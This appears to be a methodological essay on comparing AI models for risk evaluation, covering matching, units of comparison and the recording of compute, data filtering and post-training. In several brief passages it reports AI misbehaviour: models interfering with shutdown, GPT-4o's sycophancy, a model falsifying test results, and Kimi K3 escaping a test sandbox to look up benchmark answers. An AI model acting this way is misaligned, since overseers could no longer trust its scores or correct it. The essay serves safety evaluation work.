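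To tell whether a variable is safe to match on, an evaluator can ask whether its value would have been different if the developer had not made the change. This test follows Rosenbaum's distinction between covariates, which have the same value whether or not the treatment happens, and outcomes, whose value may depend on the treatment. Pretraining compute would have been the same under either post-training recipe, but the finished model's benchmark score might have been different.

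Whether a measurement is a covariate or an outcome depends on the change being studied. A base model's benchmark score is a covariate in a study of post-training but an outcome in a study of new pretraining data. If a developer introduces a change gradually, it may be unclear which measurements came before it, and Rosenbaum treats such uncertainty as a mark of a poorer study.

Matching models on a factor that affects capability but comes before the recipe change, such as pretraining compute, does not hide the recipe's effect. Cinelli and colleagues note that it may make the estimate more precise. If developers mostly try new recipes on their largest models, pretraining compute is a confounder and the evaluator has to match on it.

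As a general rule, the 2024 textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* advises against controlling for variables determined after the treatment when estimating a causal effect. Rosenbaum's 1984 paper on the subject, quoted in a 2015 blog post, allows an exception when a later measurement can stand in for an important earlier one that nobody recorded. For example, a student's test scores in the second year of high school might stand in for scores from before high school. An outsider who does not know which base model a company used may likewise have nothing better than the finished model's benchmarks.

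Rosenbaum warned that the estimate can be biased with or without such an adjustment, and recommended trying a range of assumptions about how much the treatment itself changed the later measurement. An outsider who saw only the table above, and didn't know that both groups shared their base models, could conclude only that the recipe raised the rate by somewhere between 0 and 4 percentage points. The increase would be 0 if the recipe had no effect on capability, and 4 points if it produced the whole gap in capability.

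Excluding cases from an analysis can look like ordinary data cleaning but lead to a similar mistake. Rosenbaum's *Comment* (2006) discusses a simulated medical trial with 325 patients in each group, in which 16 treated patients and 111 untreated patients died. Among the survivors, quality of life seems better in the untreated group. But when the analysis ranks death below any quality of life, the typical treated patient does better. Looking only at survivors left out most of the treatment's effect. An evaluator who counts harmful actions only in the runs where a model finished its task risks the same error, because a new recipe may change which runs the model finishes.

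### When equal capability is the right match

When the evaluator wants to know whether a model is more prone to harm than equally capable models, equal capability is the right match. In the invented case, the model is no more prone to harm than those models. The recipe did not increase its tendency to harm beyond the effect of the extra capability, so tighter permissions would probably help more than new reward signals.

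Equally capable models can differ widely in propensity. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which tests models in a simulated world of crime, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally good at carrying out each turn but differed widely in propensity to do excessive harm. It warns against calling a model safer merely because it does worse on dangerous tasks. Further training or a better harness (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) could supply the missing ability.

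Sehwag and colleagues designed their benchmark so that every model has the same dangerous capability. Each scenario has a safe tool and a harmful tool, either of which would complete the task. The harmful tool simulates the dangerous skill, so the model needs none of its own. The safe tool returns errors while the researchers add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a propensity score of 79.0% under pressure. They also found that general capability was largely unrelated to propensity. Because the benchmark gives every model the dangerous ability, this finding does not show whether more capable models do more harm in practice, where a model's own skill affects the harm it can do.

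Matching released models on capability is riskier, because an unrecorded factor may affect both capability and harm. Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this with an example from medicine. Smokers' babies die more often than non-smokers' babies, but among babies with low birth weight, smokers' babies die less often. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight. When a non-smoker's baby has low birth weight, something else must have caused it, such as malnutrition, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking.

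Matching an old-recipe model to new-recipe models on capability could make the new recipe look safer than it is. The old-recipe model must have reached that capability some other way, perhaps through heavy training on hacking tasks, and that training may also make harmful actions more likely. The evaluator can match on the hacking training too, but only if someone recorded it.

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute mostly change one feature of the situation and measure how the same model's behaviour changes, rather than comparing raw rates between models. Suppose one model interferes with shutdown much less often than others. It may care less about its own survival, or it may be less inclined to interfere with any process people have set up. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers can check whether the model interferes less when interfering would achieve nothing.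 Järviniemi and colleagues have more confidence in their results for individual models than in their comparisons between models.

### Choosing the unit

A risk score describes whatever the evaluator tested, which may not be what people use. In an extreme example, the hacking test of Claude Fable 5 largely measured Opus 4.8. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating AI risk over time, argues that risk depends on more than the model itself, since it can change with the data, computing resources and deployment conditions. An evaluator can compare weights alone, weights with safeguards, or whole systems, which also include tools and test-time compute (the computation a model uses to work out its answer).

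Both models in the comparison need the same tools. If the new model can search the web and the old one could not, the gap between their scores includes the value of web access. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same point and adds that a model that fails a test today might pass it later with better tools.

For misuse, the unit depends on what an attacker can access. As with Fable 5, the unit is the weights with safeguards for an ordinary user, and the weights alone for an attacker who gets past the safeguards. This is why some developers keep "low-refusal" versions for testing. Anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them and attach any tools they like, without the safeguards on the developer's own service. The same weights therefore need a new assessment if the developer moves them from a paid service to open release.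 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends re-testing after changes in the mode of release, training data, post-training or tools.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to show by comparison that a new model's risk is acceptable, and they need different units of comparison. A developer may show that the new model is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards. This compares the models' weights, with the tools held equal. Or the developer may show that the new model is about as capable as one that certain safeguards made safe. This argument also requires similar safeguards on the new model, so the unit of comparison has to include them.

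For misalignment, the model initiates the harmful action, so the natural thing to compare is the whole system as people will run it, with its real tools, permissions and monitoring. A low-refusal version can mislead here, because the fine-tuning that removes refusals may change other propensities too. Classifiers that block questions about weapons matter little if the concern is that a model will falsify a test result while writing ordinary code. The best comparison models are probably those with similar post-training that have done similar work with similar freedom.

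The two kinds of risk also need different baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical rates and past cases to estimate how often a harm would occur without language models, then estimates how much the models add. It notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. A rival's equally dangerous model is also less of an excuse when the risk is loss of control. A criminal who already has one capable model may gain little from a second, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that two models with complementary strengths could do together what neither could alone. By contrast, misaligned models at two companies are separate sources of harm, and neither reduces the risk from the other.

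A single overall rating hides these differences. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public dashboard where users can adjust how much the risk ratings depend on capability as well as behaviour. These adjustments can substantially change the order of the models. An evaluator will therefore probably need at least two comparison sets for one new model, one for misuse and one for misalignment.

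### Writing the question down

Rosenbaum recommends writing a protocol before examining the outcomes. An evaluator of AI models will often have seen many of the published scores already, so the protection is weaker than in medicine. Even so, a written question makes it harder to switch to a more convenient one after choosing the models. One paragraph is enough, with the words in italics filled in:

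> This comparison will inform *the decision* on *the date*. It concerns *one risk*, measured by *the score* under *these instructions, tools and test-time compute*. The unit compared is *weights alone, weights with safeguards, or the whole system*, in *the exact snapshot*, and the harm would come from *a person with this access, or the model itself in this role*. The comparison will answer one question: *what score to expect, given what is known today; whether this change in training raised the score; how much the model adds to the risk from what these people can already use; or whether the model is more prone to harm than others of equal capability on this test*. The comparison models should resemble the new one in *these respects* and may differ in *these others*. If the question is about a change in training, the value of every variable used for matching was set before that change, except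 *this variable, for this reason*. *This result* would change the decision.

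## Recording compute, data and post-training

To match models on what went into them, an evaluator needs the same facts about every candidate, in the same units. Public databases already hold some of these. DataHub hosts a copy of Epoch AI's list of about 21,000 AI models, with columns for parameters (another word for weights) and training compute, and separate notes on post-training compute. A comparison of risks needs a fuller record:

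| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Identity | The exact snapshot, its base model, and any teacher model it learned from |
| Size | Total parameters, and how many of them the model uses for each token |
| Pretraining | Number of tokens and number of operations |
| Other compute | Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teacher models, each on its own line |
| Effective compute | The estimate, its range, and the test or text behind it |
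| Data | Shares of web text, code, books and academic work; cutoff date; anything close to the evaluation |
| Filtering | What the developer removed, by what method and at which stage |
| Post-training | Stages in order; tasks and amount of reinforcement learning; sources of reward; safety training |
| Test conditions | Instructions, tools, attempts, test-time compute, and safeguards on or off |

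The evaluator should note beside each entry whether it came from the developer, an outside estimate or a guess, and should leave the entry blank if there is no information. If a developer has published nothing about filtering and the evaluator writes "none", the model will look like one whose developer did not filter the data.

### Counting operations

For each token a model reads, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, so training costs about six operations per parameter per token:

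> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Training each model took about 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11), or 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI advises counting only the active experts. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from Moonshot AI, gives 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. Using the active parameters, the estimate is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameters gives 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times as much. That error would wrongly put Kimi K2's pretraining well above 10^25 FLOP, the amount of training compute beyond which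 EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Developers don't always publish the active parameter count. Moonshot withheld it when announcing the later Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. An outsider who has only the total can calculate an upper limit but not an estimate.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved (the utilisation). In Epoch AI's example, 2,500 chip-days on a processor capable of 125 trillion operations a second, at 30% utilisation, come to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The utilisation is usually an assumption, and at 40% the answer would be a third higher. An evaluator who can use both methods should, because a large disagreement between them probably means one of the published facts is wrong.

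### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

Reinforcement learning uses compute that the formula leaves out, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes another six. Running reinforcement learning on a model the size of Kimi K2 with 1 trillion tokens of attempts would therefore take about 8 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 9% of the pretraining figure. If the developer discarded half the attempts before training, the total would fall to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

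Adding reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute gives a misleading total, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning can improve a model much more than one spent on pretraining, as o1 showed. The essay that Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind writers gives DeepSeek's R1-Zero as a second example. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. The essay also estimated that compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. An evaluator who records only the total will therefore miss a growing part of the difference between models.

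Synthetic data is training text that another model wrote. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing it took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, though Epoch AI calls that an extreme case. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% as much training compute, so its own training compute would have been a very poor guide to what it could do.

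Accounting rules differ on which compute to include. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training but leaves out supporting work such as generating data. The EU requires developers to count everything that contributes directly to updating the parameters, including generating synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For a distilled model, they must also count the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would include nearly all the compute a project uses, including discarded trial runs.

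The choice can change the answer several times over. Here is how the rules would apply to an invented student model whose teacher is the developer's own unreleased model:

| Part of the work | Operations (10^24 FLOP) | Epoch AI | EU | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.5 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
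| Generating synthetic data | 0.5 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Training the teacher | 20 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Discarded trial runs | 2 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Total | | 3.5 | 24 | 26 |

Casper and colleagues want a broad rule because a narrow one encourages companies to move work into exempt categories. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines for the same reason, because the guidelines leave out discarded branches. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million without including the teacher model. They would exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others, and work done only to reduce risks to society.

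An evaluator looking for similar models has a different purpose from a regulator closing loopholes. The evaluator can learn something about a company's budget from its discarded runs, but very little about the finished model. The teacher model, however, may explain much of what the student model can do. It is safest to record each compute figure separately and add them up only when a rule requires it. Casper and colleagues also recommend itemised reports, which would let an evaluator keep the figures separate.

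The teacher's identity may matter more than its compute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. If the accusation is true, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. That could explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on cyber tests. This hypothesis depends on an unproven allegation, but it is a good reason to record which safeguards the teacher had when it produced the data.

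### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts for better methods. To estimate it, researchers train models of several sizes by one reference method and plot performance against compute. They use the curve to find how much compute the reference method would need to perform as well as the new model, and that amount is the new model's effective compute.

Rathi and Radford (2026) used this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to measure the effect of removing a subject from the training data. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, with and without its medical content. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small hardly acquire the latter. When they removed individual medical tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about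 one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on questions about biology, other sciences or the humanities.

A model can therefore have almost full effective compute in one subject and almost none in another. This is a serious problem for any rule that uses a single figure, such as Anthropic's fivefold limit on pretraining gains, because a model could stay within the limit on average while making a large jump in the subject that matters for a risk.

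The adjustment for training efficiency is also uncertain. Moonshot said that training K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, measured by the improvement from a given amount of compute. If a developer claimed the same gain for a new model trained with three times its predecessor's raw compute, the new model's effective compute would be 7.5 times its predecessor's. But if the true efficiency gain could be between 1.5 and 4 times, effective compute could be between 4.5 and 12 times the predecessor's, and nobody could say whether the model was within a fivefold limit.

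Gains from post-training are harder still to measure. Researchers sometimes express them as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute a model would have needed to do as well without the improvement. Eli and Joel, in a write-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how these gains grow over time, but called their results very rough and the existing data insufficient. They recommended studying benchmarks for dangerous capabilities directly instead of relying on an average task, which fits what Rathi and Radford found about medicine.

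Calculating effective compute requires measuring performance, so an evaluator who matches models on it is partly matching on capability. Because this can hide the effect of a change in training, the record should include both the raw count of operations and effective compute.

### What the data adds to a forecast

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tested how much better an evaluator can predict a model's scores by knowing more than its size and number of training tokens. They collected facts about 92 open base models with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. These included details of each model's design, the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing in its training data, and the proportion of English. (Where developers had not published the mixture, Liu and colleagues estimated it from text the models generated, a method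 that the next section covers.)

For each of 12 benchmarks, they fitted one predictor that used only parameters and tokens and another that could also use the other features. They fitted each predictor on two thirds of the models and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been the test set once. The extra features reduced the average error on every benchmark, by amounts ranging from about 3% on MathQA to about 28% on Lambada.

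These percentages are relative, and the gains in points are smaller. The table gives the average error in percentage points on three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Using size and tokens | Using all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge (with five worked examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval, writing code | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada, predicting the last word of a passage | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

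Model size and token count predict most of the differences in general knowledge scores. For code, they remove less than a third of the prediction error, so the content of the training data matters relatively more. The share of code in that data was one of the most useful additional predictors. More code went with better programming scores, but models with over 20–25% code tended to do worse on language tasks. Liu and colleagues then trained small models on different mixtures, and the results largely agreed with this pattern. Design choices unrelated to size had only minor effects, so the record above doesn't list them separately.

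The study excludes post-trained models and mixture-of-experts models, which leaves out most of the systems a risk evaluator cares about in 2026, including the whole Kimi K2 and K3 line. It has few models above 50 billion parameters, its predictors can't extrapolate far beyond the sizes they were trained on, and none of its benchmarks measures a risk. It is good evidence for recording the data mixture, but it doesn't show how much accuracy that will add for a new frontier model.

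The cutoff date, the date of the newest text in the training data, matters whenever a test uses recent material. If a hacking test asks a model to exploit software flaws that became public in the spring, a model with a cutoff that summer may have read about the fixes, while one with a cutoff the previous winter can't have. The evaluator should also record any training material that closely resembles the test, such as practice questions in the same format, because it can raise a model's score more than it raises the model's ability.

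### When filtering lowers a score that has still gone up

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. As this training increased, the model steadily became better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though Moonshot did not intend to teach it hacking.

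Moonshot traced the skill to two places, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Some came from security-related text in mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining in which developers use more specialised data. The rest came from security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because anyone would be able to download the finished model, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

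| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material from K3.1 Pro caused its score to fall by 9.5 points compared with the version that kept it. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

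The new release scored 47.7 points higher than K3, the previous release. This difference in capability combines two opposing changes. Additional training raised the score by about 57 points, and filtering reversed some of that gain. Someone who compared the new release only with K3 might wrongly conclude that the filtering had failed, and someone who compared it only with the unfiltered version might wrongly conclude that it was safer than K3.

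K3 would also have been a very poor basis for predicting K3.1 Pro's score, although the two models share a family name, a developer and a base model. An evaluator who matched on pretraining compute alone would have found K3 an almost perfect match. The models differed in their post-training, so the record needs the most detail there. DeepSeek's model, from a different family and company, scored within five points of K3.1 Pro. It is also the natural baseline for added risk, since people who could download it would gain little from K3.1 Pro, as measured by this test.

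All four figures come from Moonshot's internal test, which outsiders can't check. The comparison is still unusually useful, because developers rarely publish results both with and without such cuts.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on biology. They trained several models from scratch with the same design and number of tokens, so each used 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. One model learned from the full dataset. For others, the researchers removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter flagged any document containing two or more terms from a list of suspicious words. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In another version, an AI system reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering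 with both steps took less than 1% of the training compute.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a benchmark that uses knowledge as a proxy for the ability to cause biological harm. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on it, so they dropped the items that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version with no options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects held up. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, they resisted relearning the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models that had only post-training safeguards.

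These models had identical training compute and nearly identical general ability but differed greatly on the one score that mattered, which is strong evidence that matching comparison models on compute is not enough. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, and did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with web search may therefore resemble an unfiltered one, so the record has to list the tools as well as the filtering.

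The biology filter removed most of the targeted knowledge, whereas Moonshot's lowered the unfiltered score by about a tenth. The most likely explanation is that the filters had different kinds of target. A model can't easily work out facts about a particular virus that it has never read, but exploiting software draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Moonshot also describes filtering data only in the later stages of training, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning.

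Nobody knows yet how well the biology result carries over to the largest models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. It also suggests that models might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but notes that errors are hard to avoid in large datasets. An entry that reads only "filtered" is therefore of little use, and it should also give the method, the stage, the share of documents removed and any test of the result.

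Even a complete description of the training data may not distinguish two models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release. The developer can then offer one model with that knowledge and one without it, both trained on the same text.

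### Post-training

The record should list the stages of post-training in order, starting from the base model, because companies divide training into stages differently. For example, Moonshot calls K3.1 Pro a post-trained version of K3, but Maier's account of the security data includes mid-training, which others might group with pretraining.

For reinforcement learning, the evaluator needs to know which kinds of task the model practised (such as coding, mathematics or long jobs with tools) and how the developer produced them, as well as the number of operations or episodes. Moonshot used models to generate entire practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and Epoch AI points out that ordinary compute counts don't capture this well. A model trained to repair software is a closer comparison for cyber risk than one trained for the same number of episodes on chemistry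 questions.

The record should also include the sources of reward, which might be users' ratings, a separate reward model that scores answers, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. This entry matters for capability, since OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It may be the most important entry for propensity. A record of only compute and pretraining data would have shown nothing unusual about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Even brief fine-tuning should be recorded, since small changes sometimes have large effects.

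Safety training can look equally effective in two models but differ greatly in how well it withstands tampering. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Before any tampering, the two did about equally well. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of harmful material. However, circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information in a prompt, which filtering could not do. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. For a model with open weights, the evaluator should therefore record how the safety training performed before and after fine-tuning.

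Filtering can also affect how well safety training works. A model may need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse requests about it, and some earlier studies found that models that had seen less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to it. But Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. The evidence is too mixed to predict refusal from filtering alone, so the record should cover both filtering and safety training.

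### Test conditions

Developers often publish enough detail to show whether two models were tested under similar conditions. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the reasoning effort (the highest setting), the amount of randomness in the answers and the harness for each coding test, and reports some results both with and without tools. For the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness and took most of the other models' results from a public leaderboard, so the scores come from a mixture of harnesses.

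The number of attempts allowed per task can change the apparent size of an effect. In Moonshot's hacking test, which allowed three attempts at each task, the unfiltered model scored 90.5% and the released model 81%, a difference of 9.5 points. Suppose, unrealistically, that every task was equally hard and each attempt was independent. A model with probability p of solving a task in one attempt would then solve it within three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^3. The single-attempt scores would be about 54.4% and 42.5%, so the effect of filtering would be roughly 12 points. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true single-attempt scores are probably different, but an evaluator should not compare a three-attempt score with a one-attempt score.

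Safeguards matter just as much. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that UK and US government testers disabled the system-level safeguards of closed American models when comparing them with K3. The results therefore compare underlying ability rather than what an ordinary user could do with the public versions. The testers also ran only some of the evaluations on K3 because of how they had to host it, which made their estimate of its overall capability less certain.

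The choice of target made a large difference too. Both tests required the model to run code of its choice on the target. K3 succeeded on none of the government test's 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, while the most capable comparison models succeeded on 20 on average. On Moonshot's own test, which used software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js and supplied the source code and a hint, K3 solved a third of the tasks. An evaluator who recorded either result only as "K3's hacking score" would leave out the test conditions needed to interpret it.

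Internet access needs its own entry. In August, K3 escaped a test sandbox (an isolated environment) and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A score obtained that way is some evidence of how the model tends to behave, but very little evidence of the capability the test was meant to measure.

### Which entries matter for which risk

Few evaluators will be able to fill in every entry for every candidate, so they should start with those most likely to affect the risk in question. The evidence about which entries matter is strongest for biological misuse, where researchers have trained otherwise identical models on different data. For misalignment, the evidence comes more from developers' reports on their own models, though experiments on test conditions are also informative.

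| Risk | Entry to fill in first | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Filtering of hazardous biology from pretraining | O'Brien and colleagues removed the targeted knowledge without changing compute or general ability | Controlled experiment, but on small models and questions about knowledge |
| Biological misuse | Search tools and supplied documents | The same filtered models did well when the prompt contained the answer | Controlled experiment with the same limits |
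| Cyber misuse | Amount and kind of reinforcement learning | Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks, against 33.3% for K3 | One company's test, with several changes in post-training at once |
| Cyber misuse | Security material in mid-training and reinforcement learning | Removing it lowered the score from 90.5% to 81% | Direct comparison, but one pair of models and an internal test |
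| Cyber misuse | Safeguards during the test | Claude Fable 5 made no progress on cyber tasks when its classifiers blocked requests, though Mythos 5 has the same weights and scored far higher | Direct comparison by the developer |
| Misalignment | Sources of reward and their weights | OpenAI's early assessment was that new reward signals helped make GPT-4o sycophantic | A developer's explanation after the event |
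| Misalignment | Goals, instructions and tool descriptions in the test | Järviniemi and colleagues found large effects from goals and instructions, and Sehwag and colleagues from the names of harmful tools | Controlled experiments in simulated settings |

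## Working with models whose training is undisclosed

Outsiders cannot fill in most of that record for a leading model. For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens but gives no figure for compute. Other evidence can fill some of the gaps, though rarely with a single number.

### What developers disclose

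*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score fell from 58 to just under 41, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which revised many of its questions and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously made public. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025.

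A company can release a model's weights without disclosing much about how it trained the model. Anyone can download the main models of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, yet these three companies averaged 30 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues also found that no company they assessed adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

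System cards are long, but they mostly cover test results. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, a description that would fit almost any large model.

The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of each model's training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline". The form has no field for compute, and for text it offers three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Two models in the middle band could differ by a factor of 10,000, and the top band has no upper limit. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these summaries, found six models in the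 top band and five in the middle one. GPT-6 Astra is in the top band, and so is Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). An evaluator who matched models by band would treat these two as equivalent, even though the amounts of text used to train them could be very different.

Other parts of the form are more useful. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tune of an earlier model, that some of its data dates from as late as August 2026, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 wrote some of its synthetic data. Anthropic says only that some of Opus 5's synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Both companies mention filtering, but neither says what share of documents it removed.

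The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries. The best grades went mostly to smaller open projects, such as those of the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 got C and D+. AIAL also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it found none. They include Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which all featured in Anthropic's arguments about whether one model's safety case covers another. The list is preliminary, and some summaries are hard to find, so a few of the missing ones may exist.

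Some outsiders see more in confidence than developers publish, but METR still could not verify the compute estimates in Anthropic's unredacted 2025 report. Government testers can measure a closed model's behaviour better when they run it without its safeguards, but they may not learn from this alone how the developer trained it.

### Estimating compute from hardware, time and price

Epoch AI's *Estimation* grades each entry in its database as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and each grade corresponds to a 90% range. The range extends by a factor of 3 on either side of a confident figure, 10 for a likely one, and 31 for a speculative one, so the ends of a speculative range are nearly a thousandfold apart. GPT-4's figure belongs in the speculative grade because it depends on secondhand reports, from which Epoch AI could only roughly estimate the training time.

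Outsiders can build such a range, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5's training compute. It estimated the number of chips partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and the length of the run from its likely start and end dates. The low and high figures for both are 10th and 90th percentiles. The chip is Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of a chip's top speed.

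| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Share of top speed achieved | 30% | 50% |
| Product, in FLOP | 9 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^26 |

The bottom row is too wide for an 80% range, because all three quantities are unlikely to be at their low ends together. If they vary independently, each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and 30% and 50% are also percentiles, then the 80% range for the product is about 1.4 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The calculation also assumes OpenAI used 16-bit numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a wrong guess about the format could shift the whole range.

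An outsider who knows what a training run cost can also estimate its compute from the price of chip time. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at between $1.50 and $3 an hour. At those prices, a hypothetical $400 million run would have bought between 133 million and 267 million chip-hours. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that is 1.9 × 10^26 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, a twofold range that comes entirely from the uncertainty about price.

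A company's total compute is an upper limit on the compute used to train any one of its models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announces estimates of this total for five leading developers. The limit is usually too high to help much. For example, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed, that would pay for 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than seven times the top of the estimated range for GPT-4.5.

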